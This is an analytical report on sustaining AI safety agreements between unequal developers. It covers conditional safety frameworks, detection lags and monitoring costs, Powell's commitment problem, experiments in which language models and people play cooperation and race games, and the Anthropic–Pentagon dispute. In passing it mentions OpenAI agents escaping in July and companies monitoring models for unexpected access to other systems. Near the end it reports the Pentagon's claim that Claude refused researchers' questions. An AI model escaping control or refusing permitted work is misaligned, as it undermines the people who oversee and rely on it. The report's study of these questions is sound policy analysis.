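Other leading developers have published similar conditions. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind described the measures in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

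A conditional promise can be easier to believe than an unconditional one, so such clauses are not necessarily loopholes. Suppose the stronger party in the running example promises to keep the limits whatever the weaker party does. If the weaker party then breaks them, the stronger party gets 3 by keeping its promise and 5 by abandoning it, so few people will expect it to keep the promise. The promise also gives the weaker party a reason to cheat, since it would get 6 by breaking the limits and only 4 by keeping them.

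The stronger party could instead promise to keep the limits only as long as the weaker party does. It would then never have to accept a payoff of 3. If it can respond immediately, the weaker party gets 4 by keeping the limits and 1 by breaking them. The condition therefore makes the promise easier for the stronger party to keep and gives the weaker party good reason to comply. Anthropic's change of policy could help a safety agreement in the same way, if its rivals believe that it would follow the stricter measures once they did.

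The same condition can let all the developers weaken their safeguards together without any of them breaking its word, because each promise depends on the others. One company that never accepted the limits may be enough to start this. Suppose a developer will follow the strict measures only if all five of its rivals do, and each rival has an independent 90 per cent chance of complying. All five will then comply only 59 per cent of the time, or 33 per cent if each rival's chance is 80 per cent.

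Mistakes can have the same effect. If one developer has a 5 per cent chance in each period of wrongly concluding that another has relaxed its rules, and nobody ever returns to the stricter rules, the agreement has only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten periods. The developer making the judgement also has an incentive to find that a rival has relaxed its rules, because that finding frees it from its own limits.

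Anthropic worried that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Conditional policies can have the same result unless someone other than the developers decides whether the condition is met. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment helps a little, because others can then dispute its reasoning. Anthropic thought the best solution was probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough.

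### Testing contracts and mediators on language models

An enforceable contract can solve the problem in a single period. In the running example, if a party that breaks the agreement alone must pay the other more than 3, each party does better by keeping the agreement, whatever the other does. But the stronger party cares about what it expects to pay, so if it thinks the lab has only a one-in-four chance of collecting, the compensation has to be more than 12.

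Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation among language models. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, a trust game in which one player can invest and the other can share the return, and the traveller's dilemma, in which the player who names the lower price gains at the other's expense.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points. They ran every combination of models, game and mechanism three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

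In the repeated games, each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. In the reputation games, the models changed partners every round but could see each new partner's past behaviour. In the other two versions, the models proposed mediators in one and contracts in the other, then voted on which proposal to use. A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of everyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all the players know in advance. It might cooperate if everyone delegates and defect if anyone does not, so a third party carries out the players' conditional promise. A contract sets payments between the players that depend on what they do.

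The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which the more successful models gradually became more common.

| Mechanism | Mixed group of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (partner's own record) | 0.32 | Not tested |
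| Reputation (with the records of earlier partners) | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The differences are larger than theory would suggest. Tewolde and colleagues proved that mediators and contracts can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, and that repetition and a full reputation record can too if future rounds are likely enough. None of the four rules out universal defection. Reputation did badly partly because the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record.

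Contracts produced the largest total but divided it unevenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received if everyone had simply cooperated, because the other models paid it. GPT-4o averaged 0.45. If something similar happens between organisations, a lab with weaker negotiators could get a poor deal even from a contract that makes both sides comply.

The experiment gives very little evidence about what would bind a company or a state. The models had no shareholders, no staff and no history with one another, and none of them could buy a partner or cut off its computing power. More importantly, the software carried out every contract and every mediator's plan automatically and at no cost. No player could dismiss the mediator, rewrite the contract after signing it or refuse to pay. By contrast, Google could dismiss DeepMind's ethics board, and Anthropic could rewrite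 its own policy.

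## Whether a breach can be detected while the weaker party can still respond

Every penalty described so far, from a lost contract to a boycott, begins only after someone notices the breach. The detection lag is the time between a breach and when the other party can see it and respond. In the running example, the lab sees a breach before the next period begins. That assumption is reasonable for a public product launch, but a company that trains a model in its own data centres may be able to hide the training for months.

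### What a delay does to the agreement

Suppose the lab needs *L* periods to notice a breach. The stronger party gets 9 in each of those periods and 5 in every later one, so the breach is worth

[9(1 − δᴸ) + 5δᴸ] / (1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is worth 6 / (1 − δ). The stronger party therefore complies only if

**δᴸ ≥ 0.75.**

The same calculation for the weaker party gives δᴸ ≥ 0.40.

| Periods before the other side notices | Stronger party's threshold | Weaker party's threshold |
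|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the stronger party gets 60 from keeping the agreement. It gets 57.6 from a breach that stays hidden for two periods and 60.8 from one that stays hidden for three, so a third period of secrecy makes breaching the better choice. Slow detection also hurts the lab directly. In each period that the lab observes limits its partner has secretly dropped, it gets 0, which is 1 less than it would get with no agreement.

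Inspections can help even if they miss some breaches. If a breach has a chance *q* of being detected in each period, the stronger party's threshold is 3 / (3 + *q*). The threshold is 0.86 when *q* is 50 per cent, about the same as with a fixed lag of two periods, and 0.97 when *q* is 10 per cent.

The parties can also choose limits that are easy to observe. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. The article argues that nobody can observe the pace of AI development from outside, since a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. If so, an agreement on pace would need inspectors inside the companies.

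### Why a lead gained in secret lasts

Fudenberg and Koh added secrecy to their model of two developers, in which firms may keep to the pace of safety research if racing is dangerous enough. In this version, each firm deploys a new AI model after a fixed lag *L*, and its rival learns of it only then. Profits and danger depend only on deployed models. Both firms begin by advancing at *g*, the speed of safety research.

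A firm that cheats develops at full speed while its rival continues at *g*. When the rival finds out, the cheating firm is ahead by *L*(1 − *g*). The rival then races too, but both firms have the same top speed, so the lead never shrinks. The cheating firm keeps its higher profits until a disaster ends them.

Whether joint pacing can survive depends on the effective hazard:

- If it is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), no lag is short enough to sustain pacing.
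- If it is at least (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium however long the lag.
- In between, pacing is an equilibrium only up to a longest lag *L*\*, at which cheating is worth exactly as much as pacing. This case also requires the hazard to stay below (1 − *g*)α however far the firms race.

The earlier numbers (α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3) show how to find *L*\*. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the leading firm is above the safety level. Pacing is then worth 0.40, and cheating is worth

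(1 − e^(−2.4*L*)) / 2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*) / 2.9.

The first term covers the time when only the cheating firm has faster models on the market, and the second covers the race after its rival responds. The total reaches 0.40 when *L* is about 0.61. By then the cheating firm would have a lead of about 0.30, and its profits would be about 36 per cent higher than in a level race.

With a hazard of 0.6, the longest lag falls to about 0.09. Time in the model has no calendar unit, so these figures don't translate into months. But when the danger is only just great enough to justify restraint, even brief secrecy can undo that restraint. Racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so fast detection makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

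A small lab with a lower top speed would do worse than the rival in this model, because the gap would keep growing after the lab discovered the breach. The model also assumes that hidden systems are harmless until their developer deploys them, which is too optimistic given that OpenAI's agents escaped in July.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for example to an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

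### Why an agreement to pause may have a time limit

The time available for a response can shrink even if nobody cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier AI development while continuing safety research. The follower starts six months behind the leader. If it secretly resumes development on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

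The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart its own programme. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, and in Gan's calibration it doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later therefore catches up faster from the same starting point, taking 8.6 months if it cheats after one year and 5.7 months after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a breach would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

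Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. In the example, each gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival doesn't answer in time, and 1.0 from an open race. Suppose inspectors find breaches at a rate of *m* per month and the response window is *w* months. A breach then escapes notice for the whole window with probability e^(−*mw*), and each country complies if

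2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−*mw*) + 1.0(1 − e^(−*mw*)),

which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. At that level inspectors would catch only about 32 per cent of breaches in time. This is enough to deter a country that weighs the costs and benefits, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and cooperation raises it by only 1.5 over an open race, so neither will accept an *m* above about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by this maximum gives a critical window of 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, inspections could still deter a breach, but they would lower each country's payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

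| Terms of the agreement | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer, which raises the value of keeping to it. The example stops applying at 31.8 months, because the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up.

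A slow response can do as much damage as slow detection. Gan cites a 1989 US assessment of verification for START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. The assessment distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a violation matters and having countermeasures ready in time. A small lab needs time for all three. If it notices a breach in a month but then takes a year to find another cloud supplier, its partner has 13 months to exploit the breach.

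The country that discovers a breach must also want to respond. In the main example, it restarts development because that gives it a payoff of 1.0, while waiting gives it 0.6. But the example is calibrated to a scenario in which full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. When Gan puts the scenario's risks into the game, the leader would at first rather let the follower advance than join a race. Its threat to end the agreement becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can be sustained only from then until month 10.4. The danger that gives both sides a reason to sign can therefore also make that threat hard to believe.

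These dates are illustrative because Gan chose the countries' payoffs and monitoring costs without data to estimate them. In the calibration, a follower that overtook the paused leader would still lose the longer race after the leader restarted, so a breach benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The more general result is that a fixed inspection standard becomes less adequate as computing power grows, so a long agreement should either tighten its inspections over time or schedule the pause to end earlier.

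### When inequality gives more time

Gan finds that a gap in capability or computing power can make agreements easier to sustain, contrary to what most of the earlier arguments suggest, because the country that is behind has further to go before it would benefit from cheating. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

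| Position of the two countries | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Main example: follower six months behind, with much less compute | 18.9 |
| Follower six months behind, with equal compute | Never |
| Equal capability and compute; a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal capability and compute; a 6-month lead is decisive | Never |
| Main example, but the leader expects 60 per cent of the control after an open race | 2.9 |
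| Main example, but the leader expects 45 per cent | 25.7 |

The last two rows show that unequal stakes can take away the extra time that a gap in capability gives the countries. In the main example, each country expects to have half the control over AI after an open race. If the leader instead expects 60 per cent, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat.

Even the helpful effect mainly protects the stronger party. A leader with a long response window can sign without much fear that a small rival will secretly overtake it. The small lab has to worry about cheating by a company that is already ahead. Gan assumes, rather than derives, that the follower has 12 months to respond to a breach by the leader. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress gives the leader a decisive advantage, cooperation ends at month 12.4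 instead of 18.9.

Inequality may therefore make a dominant company more willing to sign without giving the lab any more time to respond to a breach. How soon the lab can see inside the company matters more to the lab.

### The pledges of late 2026

AI companies made several promises in late 2026 that could affect how quickly outsiders learn of a breach.

| Date | Promise | Who can check it | Who can enforce it |
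|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Anthropic will give outside evaluators access similar to employees'; OpenAI soon promises the same | The evaluators, as far as the company lets them | Nobody outside the company |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits | Auditors that the companies hire | Nobody, because the accord is voluntary |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays training its next model and limits the use of new models in research | Anthropic, and its evaluators if they can see the relevant records | Anthropic, and to a small extent its investors |
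| 3 December | The accord's signatories set dates for audits and controls | Their auditors and board committees | Nobody outside the companies |

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company follows its own safety practices, and examine training processes as well as finished models. Amodei said they could do this "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to adopt the arrangement.

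This pledge could shorten the detection lag more than the other three, because evaluators inside a company can see a model long before its release. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Unlike those supervisors, who act with a regulator's authority, the evaluators depend on the company for their access.

That access already seems narrower than the companies promised. Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this but wrote that the labs were not providing full employee-like access, partly because they had intellectual property to protect. This is one commentator's judgement, though the motive is plausible. States have a similar problem with arms inspections, which can weaken their security by revealing secrets. Gan acknowledges that the monitoring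 cost in the model does not include this risk.

A small lab also has to learn what the evaluators find. If they report only to the company's managers, the company will discover its own breaches sooner, but the lab won't. An agreement should therefore require the evaluators to tell the lab about any breach within a fixed time. They could do so without revealing the company's technical secrets.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, endorsed Amodei's call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this could make an agreement harder to sustain, because the longer a company keeps its best models to itself, the larger the lead it can build before rivals see it.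 Withholding releases may still prevent misuse, but it makes inside access more important.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic also decided that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Research on safety and security is exempt.

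Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date or would see the new one. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as safety research under the 14-day rule. The article still accepted that the company had delayed something, because it disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk provides some outside enforcement, but it protects investors and would not help a small lab that had relied on the promise.

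Amodei also wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. A longer wait gives people more time to study the model, but it also increases the gain from secretly skipping the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported Amodei's view that leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that skipped a 90-day wait could gain about three months on a rival that observed it, which might be as large as the gap between them. The law would therefore need much better monitoring than Anthropic's 14-day rule does.

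The White House accord relies on companies to arrange their own monitoring. Reuters reported that its signatories agreed to hire auditors, set minimum standards and, by the end of 2026, form internal teams to monitor model safety. By then they are also to announce how they will monitor their models for unexpected access to other systems. Each company will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance.

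These steps should help companies notice dangerous behaviour by their own models. They are less useful against a company that breaks a promise deliberately, because the company chooses the auditor and the reviewing committee is part of its own board. The milestones Reuters listed include no penalty for missing a date and no duty to share the auditors' findings with smaller labs.

### Who bears the cost of monitoring

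Critics of such proposals argue that monitoring protects large companies from smaller competitors. David Sacks, who has served as President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to serve its own interests. Audits aren't proportionally cheaper for smaller companies. A $5 million evaluation takes 10 per cent of annual revenue at a lab that earns $50 million, but 0.01 per cent at a company that earns $50 billion.

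According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a small AI video company, argued that rules suited to developers with large legal teams let those developers write the rules and "close the club behind them". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should police itself.

Supporters can reply that the rules needn't apply to every company. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* places its requirements on frontier developers, which would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. A start-up that builds products on someone else's model would presumably escape most of these requirements. This only partly answers Le Pogam, because a small lab that tries to train a frontier model would face the costs just as it began to compete. Regulators could reduce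 this barrier by making fees proportional to revenue or computing power.

Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators also could not have financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system would make it harder for a large company to choose a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Developers would have to report serious security incidents within 15 days and could face civil penalties for false statements. These rules would bind a dominant company more firmly than the 2026 pledges, but they need legislation.

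The objection also leaves out what a small lab can gain from monitoring a stronger partner. Suppose monitoring cuts the detection lag in the running example from four periods to one and reduces each party's payoff by *M* per period. The stronger party's threshold is then 3 / (4 − *M*). If *M* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.86, compared with 0.93 without monitoring. Monitoring makes the stronger party harder to hold to the agreement only if *M* is above about 0.78.

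The stronger party has more reason to refuse this arrangement than the lab. A cost of 0.5 is half of its gain of 1 per period from the agreement, but only a sixth of the lab's gain of 3. The lab could pay both shares, which would restore the stronger party's threshold to 0.75 and raise the lab's own from 0.40 to 0.50. A real lab might not have the money, and an evaluator paid entirely by the lab would also need some independence from the lab, because otherwise the stronger party would have little reason to trust a finding against itself.

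## When bargaining between unequal parties collapses

Monitoring and penalties can protect an agreement whose terms still suit both sides. They help much less when the balance of power is changing, because one side may be unhappy next year with terms it accepts today. Unequal parties often face this problem, since the stronger one may be learning to do without the weaker one.

### How a shift in power ends an agreement

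In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) asked why two states sometimes fight a costly war when a settlement would leave both better off and each knows how strong the other is. He argued that a declining state doesn't trust a rising one to keep today's terms, and if it would lose enough by waiting, it attacks while it is still relatively strong.

In Powell's model, two parties divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. Either can use force to secure an expected share of all future benefits, but this destroys part of them. Let *B* be the total value of present and future benefits, *R* what the rising party can secure by force now, *R*′ what it will be able to secure next period, and *D* what the declining party can secure now. Bargaining breaks down if

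**δ*R*′ − *R* > *B* − (*R* + *D*).**

The left-hand side measures how much stronger the rising party becomes in one period. The right-hand side is what the two parties save by not fighting.

For a lab and a company, the equivalent of fighting is to end the relationship, for example by taking staff and research to a competitor. Suppose this destroys 10 per cent of the benefit, and the company gets 60 per cent of what remains if the relationship ends now but 80 per cent if it ends in any later period. Ending it now therefore gives the company 0.54 per period and the lab 0.36, while ending it later gives them 0.72 and 0.18.

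With a discount factor of 0.95, *B* is 20, *R* is 10.8, *R*′ is 14.4 and *D* is 7.2. The left-hand side, 0.95 × 14.4 − 10.8 = 2.88, is greater than the right-hand side, 20 − 18 = 2, so bargaining breaks down.

The lab leaves because it gets 7.2 by leaving now and less by staying. If it stays, the company can give it at most the whole benefit of 1 in this period. After that, the company will accept no less than 0.72, which leaves at most 0.28 for the lab, so staying is worth at most 1 + 0.95 × 0.28 / 0.05 = 6.32. Both would do better with a permanent split of 0.6 for the company and 0.4 for the lab than by separating, but the company can't convince the lab that it would still accept 0.6 next year.

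Patience makes this problem worse, although it helps to sustain cooperation in the running example. With a discount factor of 0.8, the lab would get 1.8 by leaving and up to 2.12 by staying. Above about 0.89, it leaves, because it gives more weight to the later periods in which its terms will be poor. For very patient parties, Powell's condition becomes

**Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,**

where Δ is the increase in the rising party's share and *d* is the fraction of the benefit that a fight destroys. In the example, 0.18 is greater than 0.10. If separation destroyed 20 per cent of the benefit instead, the comparison would be 0.16 with 0.20, and the two could stay together.

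The speed of the change also matters. Suppose the company's share rises from 60 to 80 per cent over four periods instead of one. The company can then give the lab the whole benefit in each of those periods. With a discount factor of 0.95, this makes staying worth up to 8.27 to the lab, compared with 7.2 for leaving. A lab that transfers its technology gradually is therefore less likely to have to choose between leaving at once and accepting much worse terms.

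The states in Powell's model have no court above them, but a lab and a company usually do. The lab must also have something it can take with it if it leaves. If the company already owns the lab and all its research, the lab can't protect its share by acting first, and a shift in power is more likely to lead to worse terms for the lab than to an open break.

### When the stronger party may stop needing the lab

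Suppose the stronger party in the running example has a discount factor of 0.9 and, in each period, a 20 per cent chance of no longer needing the lab. After that, its payoff no longer depends on how it treated the lab, so only the 80 per cent chance that it still needs the lab gives it a reason to comply. Its effective discount factor is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

This is below the threshold of 0.75, so the stronger party breaks the agreement while it still needs the lab.

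| Discount factor before allowing for independence | Highest chance of independence per period at which the stronger party complies |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6% |
| 0.90 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 24% |

No amount of patience makes up for a chance above 25 per cent. The lab also has to estimate this chance from outside. If it thinks the chance is 10 per cent when the company knows it is 20 per cent, the lab will calculate an effective discount factor of 0.81 and consider the agreement safe. New research teams and contracts with other suppliers are useful warning signs, but a company can have good commercial reasons for both.

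### Why a known end date undoes cooperation

A fixed end date has a more drastic effect, because the agreement unravels from the last period back to the first. A discount factor of 0.99 doesn't prevent this, and neither does extending the agreement from ten periods to a hundred.

An uncertain end is much less damaging. An agreement with a 20 per cent chance of ending after each period lasts only five periods on average, but a stronger party with a discount factor of 0.95 would still comply.

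This gives the parties a reason to extend an agreement well before it expires, so that they never reach a period they know to be the last. For example, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032, and that end date does less harm to cooperation if both companies expect to negotiate another deal.

If a final date is unavoidable, deposits can help. Suppose the stronger party leaves a deposit worth 3 with a neutral third party, and the lab leaves one worth 2. Each gets its deposit back after the final period if it has complied throughout. Neither then gains by cheating in the final period, so in every earlier period both still have future cooperation to lose. This works if each party's discount factor is at least its usual threshold and the third party can judge compliance. A government may refuse to let anyone else hold such a deposit.

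### The obsolescing bargain

Foreign investors have faced similar problems with host governments. A government that wants a mine may offer a foreign company generous terms because it lacks the money and skills to build one. Once the mine is built, the company can't move it, and the government can raise taxes or seize the mine. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. A lab that has moved its research into a stronger party's data centres can end up in the same position as the mining company.

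*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) cites evidence that governments in 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign-owned firms to give up their investments between 1960 and 1976. These firms accounted for 4.4 per cent of the value of all foreign-owned firms in those countries, so most investments survived. Richer countries also changed their terms. Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45 per cent in 1978 to 75 per cent in 1982.

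Outside punishment could make matters worse. In 1962 the US Congress required the president to suspend aid to governments that seized American property without proper compensation. The United States used this rule only once, against Sri Lanka in 1963, after Sri Lanka nationalised the distribution facilities of three American oil companies. Sri Lanka then nationalised almost all the remaining petroleum marketing facilities, since it had already lost the aid. A lab that responds to a first breach by withdrawing everything likewise has nothing left to deter a second.

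Thomas and Worrall modelled a host government that can seize the whole output of an investment in any period. If it does, the investor never invests there again. They noted that in a final period the host would certainly seize the output, so an investor who knew this would not invest. Without a final period, the host leaves the output alone if the payments it has been promised, now and later, are worth at least as much as what it could seize.

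They found that the investor should start small, increase its investment over time and delay payments to the host. As the payment dates approach, the host has more to lose, which makes larger investments safe. To see the gain in a simple version of their model, suppose an investment of *I* produces output worth 2√*I*, and both sides have a discount factor of 0.6.

| | Constant terms, every period | Improving terms, first period | Improving terms, later periods |
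|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Output the host could seize | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Payment to the host | 0.48 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Investor's profit | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.20 |

Under both arrangements, the host's payments are worth 1.20 in total at the start, and it never gains by seizing the output. But the investor's total profit rises from 0.90 to 1.14, because the promise of later payments lets it invest more from the second period on.

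A lab could apply this remedy by first giving the stronger party a limited licence, then offering better technology and a larger share of the profits for each period of compliance. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical and petrochemical firms similarly divided their investments into stages, even when this was inefficient, so that they would have something new to offer when governments demanded better terms. Imperial Oil divided its Cold Lake project in Canada into six stages after cancelling an earlier version.

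The remedy reduces the profit of the weaker party, in the example the investor, from 0.84 to 0.20 once the payments begin. Thomas and Worrall described this decline in the published version of their article (1994) as an extension of Vernon's argument. The lab also needs a series of useful things to deliver, and a lab whose value lies in a single model has nothing further to offer later.

Investors don't always lose bargaining power. Research on the Mexican car industry suggested that local businesses came to depend on foreign manufacturers and lobbied on their behalf. A lab may gain similar protection if many people inside the stronger party rely on its work and want it to continue.

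### Which party breaks first

In the running example, the stronger party has more reason to break the agreement, while in Powell's model the declining party acts first. The historical evidence is inconclusive. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that weak and rising states have gone to war, citing Germany and Japan in the Second World War, although in the standard models rising states have every reason to keep the peace while their power grows.

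*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) looked at this question in a simplified AI race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the task. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned a player more in that round, whatever the other player did. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or each player got 50 if they were level.

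The winner of the race could still lose everything. The probability was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The loser did not face this risk.

Players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The data supported neither of the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had made before the experiment, that people would be more cautious at 90 per cent than at 60 and that their attitudes to risk would affect their choices.

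The size of the prize may help explain why the higher risk had so little effect. In a race of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one player chooses Unsafe once, they win the whole prize with only a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, so their expected total is about 99 points.

The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 per cent in one version of the analysis, which was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). In another, the reduction was about 21 per cent and not significant. The pattern disappeared among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent.

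The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen it, depending on the version. These are associations, because the researchers didn't assign people to be ahead or behind. The players had equal payoffs and speeds, and no accident harmed both, so the experiment omits much of what makes a lab's position difficult.

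*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the game with seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the average share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people.

They also ran races with three to five players using two of the models. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in different positions.

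| Model and instructions | Leading or tied for the lead | In last place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no assigned personality | 19.7% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, told to be risk-seeking | 63.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no assigned personality | 83.6% | 86.5% |

Only the first row clearly fits the idea that falling behind leads to unsafe choices. Pham and colleagues suspected that the reversal in the second row arose because players who often chose Unsafe moved into the lead. They also warned that a model can recall the rules without keeping track of the game. Another, smaller model they tested recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time.

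Together, the two studies are weak evidence that the party that is behind will give up safety first, but they make it hard to assume that a small lab is always the more careful side. A lab that is losing staff and customers may be tempted to cut its own testing, and a stronger party can reasonably ask for evidence that it hasn't. The human experiment shows more clearly that unsafe choices tend to follow unsafe choices by the other side, so one visible breach could end restraint on both sides.

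### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted to change the terms of an existing relationship. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic kept its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

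After the negotiations failed, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* (2026). Secretary of War Pete Hegseth went further and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. On 3 March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

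Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because one of the laws allows challenges only in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. The cases had opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Court** | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
| **Early ruling** | 26 March: the judge temporarily blocks the designation | April: the court declines to suspend the designation |
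| **Main ruling** | 27 August: the designation is unlawful | 25 September: the designation is lawful, by two votes to one |
| **Position after the main ruling** | A permanent injunction blocks it | It remains in force while Anthropic challenges the ruling |

In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI safety. She also thought it had probably denied the company due process and acted arbitrarily. The August judgment confirmed that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

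The Pentagon kept working to remove Claude under the other law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reported that in September the Pentagon was approaching a deadline of the 30th to end all activities involving Anthropic. The Pentagon had already asked contractors to certify that they were not using the company's products.

The Pentagon's main argument was about reliability. It feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a military operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government gave the appeals court two pieces of evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use.

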